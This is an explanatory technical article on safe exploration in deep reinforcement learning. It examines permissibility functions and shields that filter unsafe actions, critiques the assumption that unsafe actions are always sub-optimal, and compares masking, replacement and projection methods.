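# Safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning with permissibility functions that filter out dangerous actions

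## What is safe exploration, and why filter actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. It tries different actions without being shown the right ones, and over time it does more of what scored well. Some of these actions may do damage, and safe exploration is the problem of preventing that. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from the learning process itself.

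Dangerous exploration matters little in a simulator, where a crash only wastes computing time. It matters much more when the agent is a physical robot or car, or controls a power grid. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expect more training to move into the real world, because some things, such as how people interact with a machine, are hard to simulate well enough. A designer who already knows that certain actions are bad can write a function before training that marks them as off limits, and block them whenever the agent picks one.

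### Learning from reward

Pole-balancing, an old test problem, illustrates the basic terms. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the cart's position, the pole's angle, and how fast both are moving. An *action* is a push to the left or right. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number, and a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, suggests a reward of +1 for every time step without a failure, where failure means that the pole falls past a set angle or the cart runs off the track. A state, action, reward, and next state together make up a *transition*, and a whole attempt is an *episode*. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens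 next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.39 of what it would count for on the next step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy, action values obey the Bellman equation,

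$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

so the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows.

In pole-balancing with γ = 0.99, keeping the pole up forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while a push that drops the pole at once is worth 0. An agent with correct action values therefore has a clear reason to avoid that push. The difficulty is in learning those values.

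Deep Q-learning stores the action values in a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the network takes the last four frames of a video game and outputs one value for each available action. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it picks at random, which is called ε-greedy exploration. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then held it constant, so the agent kept choosing at random on about one step in ten. Every transition goes into a *replay buffer*, which keeps the most recent million. At each step the algorithm draws 32 stored transitions at random, computes a target y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) for each, or y = r if the episode ended, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s,a). Drawing at random breaks up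 the strong correlation between consecutive steps, and storing transitions lets the algorithm use each one many times. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2015 version computes the target with a frozen copy of the network, the *target network*, which the algorithm refreshes only occasionally so that the target does not shift at every update.

This does not work for a steering wheel or a motor, which can take any value in a range, because finding the best action would require a separate optimisation at every step. Dividing each range into a few settings quickly produces too many combinations. Three settings for each of a robot arm's seven joints already make 2,187. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which uses two networks instead. The *actor*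 maps a state to one action, μ(s). The *critic* estimates Q(s,a), learning from a replay buffer much as in deep Q-learning, except that its target uses the actor's choice in the next state instead of a maximum over actions. Training then shifts the actor's output in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. Slowly changing copies of both networks supply the targets. To explore, the agent adds random noise to the actor's output, a = μ(s) + noise. Lillicrap and colleagues chose noise that is correlated over time because it explores more efficiently in systems with inertia. Such noise would pull a car to one side for a while, whereas uncorrelated noise would largely cancel itself out.

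### Why exploration is the dangerous part

Neither algorithm can record that an action is forbidden. The agent has only its estimate of Q, and before the first crash, no transition in the buffer distinguishes the actions that lead to a crash from the others. García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that explores at random must therefore visit an undesirable state before it can label the state as undesirable. Similarly, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge or model of its environment will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

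Neural networks generalise, so a robot can learn about cliffs without falling off every metre of one. But a single fall is rarely enough, because each batch of transitions changes the network only a little. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning usually needs millions of interactions, even in relatively simple settings.

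An agent that keeps exploring will still fail sometimes, even if its action values are correct. Suppose the pole-balancer uses ε = 0.1 and one of its two pushes would make the pole fall. It picks at random one time in ten, and half of those picks are the wrong push, so it drops the pole on one in twenty such occasions even with perfect values. García and Fernández give the example of a hovering helicopter, which ε-greedy exploration may crash constantly. More purposeful exploration is not obviously safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that an agent that coherently follows a bad plan for a long time could do more harm than one that makes scattered random moves.

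An agent can also forget to avoid dangerous actions. Once it has learned to avoid them, it rarely crashes, and the replay buffer discards its oldest transitions first, so the network eventually trains on data with almost no crashes. Its estimates for the dangerous actions can then drift, and the agent may try one again. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) cites it as the reason deep Q-networks tend to return to catastrophic states.

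An agent could make all its mistakes in a simulator and then be moved into the real world. Saunders and colleagues accept that this might work for some tasks, but they consider accurate simulation of humans infeasible for many, and safety matters most in tasks that involve humans. They also consider starting the agent with a policy copied from human demonstrations. The agent then starts out much safer, but any difference between its policy and the human's can still produce unsafe actions, and further reinforcement learning can bring back catastrophic behaviour.

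### Penalties, cost constraints and filters

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent causes it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019) uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip pays 10, careful driving completes two trips an hour, and reckless driving completes five with one collision. Careful driving earns 20 an hour and reckless driving earns 50 minus the fine, so the car learns to drive recklessly if the fine is below 30. The designer doesn't know these numbers in advance. Ray and colleagues argue that no formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty before training, and that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

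Saunders and colleagues describe setting the penalty for a catastrophe above the largest total return an episode can yield, so that no amount of reward can outweigh it. Some algorithms don't allow such a large penalty. Mnih and colleagues, for example, clip every reward to +1, 0 or −1 during training, so a long run of +1s can outweigh a single −1. Even where a large penalty is possible, its size only affects what the agent eventually prefers, because the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it.

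A constraint on expected cost separates safety from the task. The designer defines a cost c, for instance 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit d, and asks for

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where J_r is the expected return of policy π and J_c is the corresponding expectation for costs. This is a constrained Markov decision process, and Ray and colleagues want it to be the standard formalism for safe exploration. Many algorithms solve it by the Lagrangian method: they maximise J_r − λ(J_c − d), raise λ while the measured cost is above the limit, and lower it again when the cost falls below. In OpenAI's car example, the designer now picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

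That is an improvement on guessing the fine, but it still allows failures, partly because the limit applies to an average. Ignoring discounting, if a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten satisfies a limit of d = 0.1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a cost function whose constraint also bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Without discounting, the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number at or below 0.01 keeps the chance at or below 1 percent. A policy can, however, meet the probability bound and break the cost constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay under the limit with probability 1.

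Even with stricter limits, the Lagrangian method raises λ only after costs have exceeded the limit, when the car has already had its collisions. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the updates may then overshoot and oscillate around the boundary. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that its Lagrangian algorithm ensures safety only when it converges to a solution, not while it is learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead derives a bound on how badly the policy can break the constraint after each update. In practice the algorithm relies on approximations, and according to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), their errors force it to take extra steps to recover from violations, which does not always work well. Ray and colleagues support the formalism but concede that it does not by itself describe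 how to explore without breaking the constraints.

An action filter sits between the agent and the environment and checks each action before it takes effect. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the check as a function φ(s,a) that equals 1 if action a is verified as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The filter blocks any action with a value of 0, either by hiding it from the agent beforehand or by replacing it after the agent chooses it. A filter that enforces a safety requirement is usually called a *shield*.

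The filter applies the same check to an untrained agent's first random action as to a practised choice a million steps later. As long as the filter stays on, neither exploration noise nor forgetting can make the agent take an action the filter flags. Of the three approaches, only filtering can guarantee that a particular failure never happens during training.

A filter is only as reliable as its labels for unsafe actions, and those labels require prior knowledge. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists the usual sources: a model of the system's dynamics, a predefined set of safe states, or an external supervisor. Penalties and cost constraints need no such model because the agent learns about safety from experience. Krasowski and colleagues consider this their main advantage and see high potential for them where unsafe actions do no major damage. Filtering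 may also reduce performance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that safer training requires more conservative exploration, which can keep the agent from discovering a better policy, since some actions look risky only because the agent hasn't tried them often enough.

### Permissibility

Sutton and Barto's chapter includes an example of action filtering that is unrelated to safety. A robot collects empty cans in an office and can search, wait, or go back to recharge. Recharging when the battery is already high "would always be foolish", so someone who understood the task removed that action from the robot's options in that state. The robot therefore never spends time learning that the action is useless.

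In 2018, Sahisnu Mazumder and colleagues turned this kind of pruning into a general method. A *permissibility function* labels an action in a given state as permissible (1) or non-permissible (0). Its original purpose was to speed up training by letting the agent skip actions that cannot be part of the best solution. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) extended the function to unsafe actions, which the agent should also avoid. For pole-balancing, they describe the unsafe behaviour as moving the cart away from the direction the pole is tipping, once the pole has passed a certain angle. The advantage over most other shields is that writing such a rule requires no model of the physics and no computation before training.

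People may not be able to write enough of these rules. Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-coded programs for catching dangerous actions do not scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) assumes that designers cannot foresee every catastrophic action. Politowicz and colleagues reply that the rule need not be complete, because the agent generalises from the cases it covers. That may be true, but the agent must still learn from its failures in the cases the rule does not cover. The rule also checks only one action at a time, and a crash can become unavoidable several steps before any single turn of the wheel looks wrong. It is also unclear what the agent learns from an action it chose but could not carry out, or how a designer can be sure that a forbidden action was not part of the best way to do the task.

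## When does an action count as non-permissible?

Under the original definition, given by Mazumder et al. (2022) in *Knowledge-Guided Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an action is non-permissible in a state if it can never lead to an optimal solution, so there is no point in trying it repeatedly. The definition does not depend on whether the action is dangerous. Mazumder et al. built such knowledge into two deep reinforcement learning algorithms and report markedly faster training.

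In terms of action values, action a is non-permissible in state s if

$$Q^*(s,a) < \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

which means that even perfect behaviour afterwards cannot make up for having taken it. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross an open warehouse floor to a charging dock, and each step costs it one point. Driving in a circle is non-permissible, because the robot can never win back the points it spent on the circle.

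Applying this definition exactly would require the optimal action values, and with those there would be nothing left to learn. In practice, designers know only some of the bad actions, so Politowicz and colleagues label an action 1, or permissible, unless it is known to be non-permissible. The check φ(s,a) that Krasowski and colleagues use for shields has the opposite default, giving an action a 1 only once its safety is verified. Permitting unknown actions makes sense for speeding up training, where a missed bad action wastes a little time, but it is harder to defend for safety, where a missed bad action may cause an accident.

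Operations research, the study of planning problems such as scheduling and stock control, uses a function of the same form, called an *action mask*. An action usually gets a 0 because it is invalid, like shipping goods that are out of stock. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) proposes also using masks to apply human rules of thumb and to enforce actions that are provably optimal. It presents this as new, although permissibility functions, which are masks under another name, had already excluded more than invalid actions. The reason for a 0 matters because a rule of thumb might mask the best action, whereas masking an impossible action removes nothing the agent could have done.

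### Labels before and after the action

Mazumder et al. distinguish two types of permissibility by when the label becomes available. A Type 1 function needs to see the result of the action:

$$f_1 : S \times A \times S \to \{0,1\}$$

Its inputs are the state, the action, and the state that followed. For the warehouse robot, a Type 1 rule could compare the distance to the dock before and after a move and label the move 0 if the distance grew. A Type 2 function needs only the state and the action:

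$$f_2 : S \times A \to \{0,1\}$$

If the warehouse has an open stairwell, a Type 2 rule could label "drive forward" as 0 whenever the stairwell is directly ahead.

Type 1 is good enough for saving time, because the robot can make a wasteful move, get the label, and avoid repeating the move. In the stairwell case, the robot gets the label only when it is already at the bottom. Politowicz and colleagues write that Type 1 "defeats the purpose of safety", and their filter uses only Type 2.

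Someone who can predict the next state can convert one type into the other. In a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result τ(s,a), the function

$$f_2(s,a) = f_1(s,a,\tau(s,a))$$

gives the Type 1 label in advance. Many shields work roughly like this. They contain a set of safe states, predict where an action will lead, and block it if the predicted state is outside the set.

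With a hand-written Type 2 rule, the designer makes the prediction instead of the software. A rule such as "don't drive forward when the stairwell is ahead" is only as good as the designer's understanding of how the robot moves. The rule is harder to write if the floor is slippery and "drive forward" occasionally sends the robot sideways. The same action in the same state is then sometimes safe and sometimes not, so the designer has to decide how risky an action must be to get a 0. Politowicz and colleagues avoid this question by limiting their analysis to deterministic environments.

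### Adding unsafe actions

The 2024 extension puts unsafe actions on the same list as wasteful ones. The filter blocks the union of the two sets and allows the intersection of their complements:

$$A_{\text{blocked}}(s) = A_{\text{unsafe}}(s) \cup A_{\text{non-permissible}}(s)$$

$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s) = A_{\text{safe}}(s) \cap A_{\text{permissible}}(s)$$

"Non-permissible" on the right-hand side still means "cannot be optimal". An action now has to pass tests for both safety and efficiency. Driving into the stairwell presumably fails both. Driving in a circle is safe, and the filter blocks it only because it is wasteful. Cutting between two workers might be the fastest way to the dock, in which case the filter blocks it only because it is unsafe.

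Politowicz and colleagues assume that cases like the two workers do not arise. In their framework, every unsafe action is also sub-optimal, so the unsafe actions are a subset of the non-permissible ones and no optimal policy includes any of them. If this is right, the union is the old set of non-permissible actions, and the existing methods for speeding up training apply unchanged.

The filter blocks the actions on its list whether or not this assumption holds. For example, it will stop the robot from driving between the workers even if that is the fastest route. The assumption matters for the unsafe actions that nobody listed, because the agent can learn about those only from its rewards and will learn to avoid them only if they lower its return.

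### Are unsafe actions always sub-optimal?

The argument that they are has four steps:

1. An unsafe action earns r_min, the lowest reward in the environment, and every transition that is not a failure earns more than r_min.
2. An unsafe action ends the episode.
3. No reward can follow the end of the episode, so the value of an unsafe action is exactly r_min.
4. Some other action in the same state has a higher value, so the unsafe action is sub-optimal and therefore non-permissible.

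Politowicz and colleagues combine the first two steps in Assumption 1, which they consider reasonable because an unsafe action should naturally earn the least reward and count as failure. The value of exactly r_min then follows from the Bellman equation. They think the last step follows too, but it doesn't, because Assumption 1 only compares the rewards for single transitions. Whether an action is optimal depends on the sum of all the rewards that come after it, so an action can have a better immediate reward than failure and still lead to a worse total.

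Suppose the robot is 50 steps from the dock and right next to the stairwell. Each step earns −1, falling down the stairs earns −2, and there is no discounting. Both parts of Assumption 1 hold, because −2 is the lowest reward and a fall ends the episode. Driving to the dock earns −50 in total. Driving into the stairwell earns −2, or −3 if the robot waits a step first, so the optimal policy is to fall down the stairs immediately. Driving to the dock is strictly better only if the dock is one step away, and the two options are tied if it is two steps away.

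Discounting doesn't necessarily help. With γ = 0.99, the 50 steps cost about 39.5 instead of 50, which is still far more than 2.

*ROSARL* (2023) contains a small example with the same structure. With a penalty of 1 for entering an unsafe state, the optimal policy always goes straight there. With any penalty above 2, it always goes to the safe goal. The penalty has to be large enough that the agent does not enter the unsafe state just to avoid being stuck for a while in another state, where it would keep being penalized. *ROSARL* also points out that the necessary penalty depends on the size of the environment. This fits the warehouse example, where a longer floor makes the stairwell more attractive.

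The missing premise is that wherever an unsafe action is available, some safe action is worth more than failure:

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q^*(s,a) > r_{\min}$$

For the robot, the penalty for falling must therefore be greater than 50, or greater than the number of steps from the farthest point on the floor. The premise holds if ordinary steps never have a negative reward and the agent can always continue without failing. Politowicz and colleagues set up all three of their tasks this way. A step without failure earns 1 in cart-pole, 0 in lane keeping and at least 0.1 in Flappy Bird, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode early. The gap in the argument would matter in tasks that penalize the agent for using time, fuel or energy.

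Assumption 1 also fits their own rules poorly because it requires an unsafe action to end the episode at once. In cart-pole, the rule starts forbidding certain pushes when the pole is tilted by 3 degrees, but the episode ends only at 12 degrees. An agent that makes a forbidden push at 3 degrees usually collects its normal reward of 1 and carries on. Politowicz and colleagues argue that making the tilt worse invariably leads to failure and is therefore strictly sub-optimal. That would be true if the agent kept doing it, but after a single bad push, the next push can often correct the tilt. An agent that then keeps the pole up until the end scores exactly as much as one that never made the mistake, so the bad push was permissible under the definition of non-permissible. There may still be good reasons to forbid it, but they have to come from a safety requirement rather than from the return.

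### How large the penalty must be

Other work on safe reinforcement learning makes the missing premise explicit by working out how bad failure has to be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines an unsafe action more broadly, as one after which the agent reaches an unsafe state within H* steps. After a failure, the agent stays in the unsafe state forever and receives a penalty of C at every step, instead of the episode ending.

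The proof compares the best case after an unsafe action with the worst case after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect the highest ordinary reward, r_max, for H* steps and then pay C forever. After a safe action, it can stay safe indefinitely and will at worst earn the lowest ordinary reward, r_low, at every step. (Here r_low leaves out the penalty itself.) The safe action is always better if

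$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\text{low}}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

and an optimal policy will then always take safe actions.

This explains what went wrong in the warehouse. Every ordinary step has a reward of −1, so the formula requires only C > 1. A penalty of 2 is enough, provided the robot keeps receiving it at every step. At γ = 0.99, lying at the bottom of the stairs forever gives a return of about −200, compared with −39.5 for driving to the dock. Under Assumption 1, ending the episode also ends the step penalties, so the robot can avoid further penalties by failing.

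The formula also shows that the required penalty C grows quickly with the time to failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must be above about 1.9 if an unsafe action leads to failure within 10 steps. If failure can take 100 steps, C must be above about 37,600, because the agent discounts the distant penalty almost to nothing. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also proves that, under its assumptions, there is always a finite penalty threshold above which all optimal policies are safe and also optimal for the original problem with safety as a constraint. The threshold depends on the reward function, the discount rate and the longest time to failure. It grows exponentially with that time, so a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large penalty.

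These results partly answer the complaint by Ray and colleagues that no formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty. Such formulas exist, but to use them, a designer has to know how long a failure can take to unfold. Hand-written rules were supposed to make this kind of knowledge about the dynamics unnecessary.

Politowicz and colleagues expect users to define the task so that unsafe transitions have low rewards and end the episode. If the task already works like that, as a video game does, nothing has to change. Otherwise the designer has to edit the reward and get the size of the penalty right. This weakens one of their arguments for permissibility over penalties, which is that adding a safety cost to the reward changes what the agent is optimising, while their filter leaves the reward alone.

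### Guaranteed correctness

Politowicz and colleagues say that their filter has two properties that a shield should have, guaranteed correctness and minimal interference. Both ideas appear in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). There, the designer writes a formal specification of what must never happen, such as the water in a tank falling below one litre, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. Before training starts, an algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and works out which actions leave the agent a way to avoid a violation, whatever the environment does. If the model is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do, the shield labels actions correctly in every state the agent can reach.

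Politowicz and colleagues use "guaranteed correctness" to mean that the agent satisfies the user's safety specification at all times. In their proof, the blocked set is the union of the unsafe and the non-permissible actions, so a filter that blocks the whole set blocks every unsafe action.

This is true of the set in the definition, but the actual filter only has the list that the designer wrote, and Politowicz and colleagues stress that this list does not have to cover every state. Where the list has no entry, the label defaults to 1, and the filter lets an unsafe action through. In cart-pole, they deliberately chose the 3-degree threshold so that the rule would be incomplete. The rule also mentions only the pole, so nothing on the list prevents the cart from running off the track, which also ends the episode. Running off the track may not be "unsafe" as they define the word for this task,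 but then the guarantee covers only part of what can go wrong.

The agent may generalise to dangerous actions missing from the list, which is a good reason not to demand a complete list but doesn't make the filter correct. Politowicz and colleagues write that actions "generalized to be unsafe" through learning are also blocked, but this confuses blocking an action with learning to avoid it. The filter prevents only listed actions. An action that the agent has merely learned to avoid remains available, and random exploration will sometimes select it.

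The filter guarantees only that the agent never carries out a listed action, provided the filter works as designed and the replacement action is not itself on the list. Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee is also conditional, since it fails if the specification leaves out a danger or the model leaves out something the environment can do. But in their method, the designer specifies bad outcomes and the algorithm derives the bad actions for every state in the model. With a hand-written permissibility function, the designer has to work out the bad actions, and no later step checks for omissions.

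### Minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield should restrict the agent as little as possible and forbid actions "only if they could endanger safe system behavior". One version of their shield checks each action after the agent chooses it, and corrects the action if and only if it is unsafe.

A filter that also blocks wasteful actions seems unlikely to meet this standard. The robot driving in a circle endangers nobody, yet the filter stops it. Politowicz and colleagues define minimal interference slightly differently, as using the backup policy as little as possible. But blocking more actions means using the backup policy more often, at least early in training. They also argue that their shields are "more powerful" than earlier ones because the shields also prevent sub-optimal actions, and that all other safe and permissible actions remain available.

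That last condition is too easy to meet. A filter that allowed only the optimal policy's actions would count as interfering minimally, because every action it allowed would be safe and permissible. Yet it would overrule an untrained agent at nearly every step and leave it nothing to decide.

Blocking wasteful actions can still be useful. If the labels are right, the agent loses nothing it needs and trains faster, which is all that Mazumder et al. set out to achieve. But calling this minimal interference hides how its risks differ from those of blocking dangerous actions. If the designer wrongly lists a safe action as wasteful, the agent may lose the best solution without becoming any safer.

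Alshiekh and colleagues see an advantage in clearly separating the shield, which handles safety, from the learning agent, which handles optimality. A designer using permissibility could preserve much of this separation by keeping one list for safety and another for efficiency. The designer could then relax or drop the efficiency list once the agent has learned the basics, while keeping the safety list in force. This is harder with a single merged list, because the reason for each entry is no longer clear.

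### "Permissible" and "permissive"

Alshiekh and colleagues' minimum interference is close to what researchers in formal verification, the mathematical proof that systems behave as specified, call *permissiveness*. Despite the similar name, this is quite different from permissibility. An ordinary controller prescribes one action in each state. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) instead constructs *multi-strategies*, which allow several actions in a state. A multi-strategy is sound if every controller that sticks to the allowed actions satisfies the required property. The goal is to find a sound multi-strategy that is as permissive as possible, meaning that it rules out as little as it can.

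"Permissible" is a yes-or-no label for one action in one state, whereas "permissive" describes a whole set of options and comes in degrees. A permissive set can include a non-permissible action. If the required property is that the robot never enters the stairwell, a highly permissive multi-strategy lets it drive in circles all day, but a permissibility function that covers circling would forbid it. Politowicz and colleagues note that earlier work on safe reinforcement learning uses "permissibility" in a sense unrelated to theirs.

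Soundness must be a property of the whole set because choices that are acceptable individually can fail in combination. Suppose the robot must eventually reach the dock. A strategy that circles ten times and then docks succeeds, and so does one that circles a thousand times first. But a rule that permits any number of circles also permits circling forever. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, study this problem for parity games, a type of endless two-player game common in verification. They show that there may be no winning strategy that includes all the behaviours of all winning strategies, but there is always one that includes all the behaviours of the memoryless winning strategies, which choose each move from the current state alone.

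## What happens when the filter blocks an action, and what does the agent learn from it?

A label of 0 rules out an action, but the robot still has to do something, and the learning algorithm still needs a transition that includes an action. Designers can handle each of these in several ways, and their choices affect how well the agent learns and whether it can ever operate without the filter.

### One training step

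With a filter that checks the agent's choice, an episode of training runs like this:

```
s = starting state
repeat until the episode ends:
    a_prop = the agent's choice in s, including exploration
    if filter(s, a_prop) == 1:
        a_exec = a_prop
    else:
        a_exec = backup(s, a_prop)
    execute a_exec, observe reward r and next state s_next
    store the transition
    update the networks from stored transitions
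    s = s_next
```

Here `a_prop` is the proposed action and `a_exec` is the executed one. The reward and the next state always come from the executed action.

The software should add exploration noise before the check, because noise added afterward could turn a permitted action into a forbidden one before it reaches the motors.

The pseudocode leaves two things open: what `backup` returns, and which of the two actions goes into the stored transition.

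### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they change the agent's action. Let φ(s,a) be the filter's label and A_φ(s) the set of actions it permits in state s.

*Masking* removes flagged actions before the agent chooses. For a policy π that assigns probabilities to actions, the masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a|s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} \pi(a'|s)}$$

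Flagged actions get probability 0, and the other probabilities are scaled up proportionally so they add up to 1. In deep Q-learning, the agent picks the permitted action with the highest value, and when it explores, it chooses randomly from only the permitted actions. The proposed action then always passes the check, so the pseudocode never reaches `backup`.

*Replacement* lets the agent choose freely and swaps a flagged action for one from a backup policy ψ:

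$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } \varphi(s, a_{\text{prop}}) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The backup policy can draw a permitted action at random, or it can be a fixed controller that the designer trusts.

*Projection* swaps a flagged action for the nearest permitted one:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a \in A_\varphi(s)} \text{dist}(a_{\text{prop}}, a)$$

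This needs a way to measure distance between actions, which is easy for steering angles but may be impossible for a set of unrelated actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot has the stairwell directly ahead and can drive straight, turn slightly right (20 degrees) or turn hard left (90 degrees). Its policy chooses these with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the filter forbids driving straight. The executed actions then have these probabilities:

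| Method | Straight | Slight right | Hard left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Replacement, random | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Replacement, always hard left | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining actions, so hard left stays three times as likely as slight right. Random replacement splits the blocked action's 0.6 probability equally between the two turns, so the agent practices the less likely turn more than it would under masking. Projection moves all of the 0.6 to slight right because a 20-degree turn is closer to straight ahead than a 90-degree turn. The robot would therefore take the slight right turn seven times as often as it would without the filter, regardless of whether that turn is a good choice.

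When an agent has only two actions, all of these methods do the same thing, because blocking one action leaves only the other. Cart-pole and Flappy Bird each have two actions, so the results that Politowicz and colleagues report on them can't be used to rank the methods.

For continuous actions, projection concentrates exploration at the boundary of the permitted range. Suppose steering runs from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left), and a rule forbids all right turns near the right edge of the road. Projection turns every forbidden proposal into 0, so the car drives straight, even if it is already pointing at the edge of the road. For lane keeping, Politowicz and colleagues instead use a backup policy, a form of replacement, that flips the sign of the forbidden proposal. A proposal of −0.8 becomes 0.8, which steers the car back towards the middle. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues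 found that projecting onto the boundary often left few permitted actions at the next step, and that several unsafe proposals in a row could quickly leave the agent with very little choice.

Masking is harder when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the agent's whole range down to the permitted one. If the full steering range is −1 to 1 and only −0.5 to 0.5 is allowed, a proposal of −0.8 becomes −0.4. Their version requires the two ranges to have the same centre, so it doesn't cover a rule like "no right turns", which leaves a range from 0 to 1.

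Masking needs a label for every action at every step, whereas replacement needs a label only for the proposed action, plus one backup action known to be safe. The difference is trivial for a hand-written rule but can be large for a filter that must predict each action's consequences. None of the methods works in a state where the filter forbids every action.

### Four ways to store a blocked step

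Suppose the robot proposes driving straight and the filter makes it turn hard left. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record this, which they call learning tuples:

| Their name | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Straight | The reward received |
| Adaption penalty | Straight | The reward received, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Hard left | The reward received |
| Both | Straight, and separately hard left | With the penalty for straight, without it for hard left |

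The next state is the same in every case. When the filter masks discrete actions, the proposed and executed actions are identical, so the naive and safe-action records are also the same.

The naive record lists the action as "straight" even though the robot turned left. This is accurate if the filter counts as part of the environment, because choosing "straight" then makes the robot turn left whenever the stairwell is ahead. The agent learns the value of choosing "straight" with the filter in place.

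Suppose the filter blocks the robot from going straight, and its expected return is −20 after turning hard left and −26 after turning slightly right. If the filter always substitutes hard left, the agent learns a value of −20 for "straight" as well, so it has no reason to stop proposing the blocked action. If the filter picks one of the two turns at random, the learned value of "straight" is their average, −23. Adding a penalty of 5 to the fixed substitution lowers the value to −25, so the agent learns to propose the left turn itself. In principle, the penalty does not lower the agent's return in the long run, because the agent can avoid it by always proposing a permitted action.

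Whether to store the proposed or the executed action depends on whether the algorithm is *on-policy* or *off-policy*. An on-policy algorithm learns only from actions that its current policy has chosen. The widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), for example, collects a batch of experience, makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and then collects a new batch. Its calculation assumes that actions appear in the batch about as often as the policy picks them. Storing proposed actions preserves this assumption. Storing executed actions breaks it in the stairwell example, because the policy picks hard left only 30 percent of the time, but a fixed backup makes it 90 percent of the executed actions.

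An off-policy algorithm, such as deep Q-learning or DDPG, can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. Updating Q(s, hard left) requires data on what happened after a hard left turn, regardless of whether the agent or the filter chose it. Storing the executed action correctly records which action led to the outcome. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend storing the executed action only for off-policy methods, and they recommend the penalty wherever possible.

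### The maximum in the Q-learning target

An agent that stores only executed actions never records a transition for driving straight at the stairwell. Its network still estimates a value for that action, based on what it has learned elsewhere. That value may be high, because driving straight has probably worked well on the rest of the warehouse floor.

This matters even though the filter will never let the robot do it, because ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions in the next state. The remedy is to take the maximum over permitted actions only:

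$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_\varphi(s')} Q(s', a')$$

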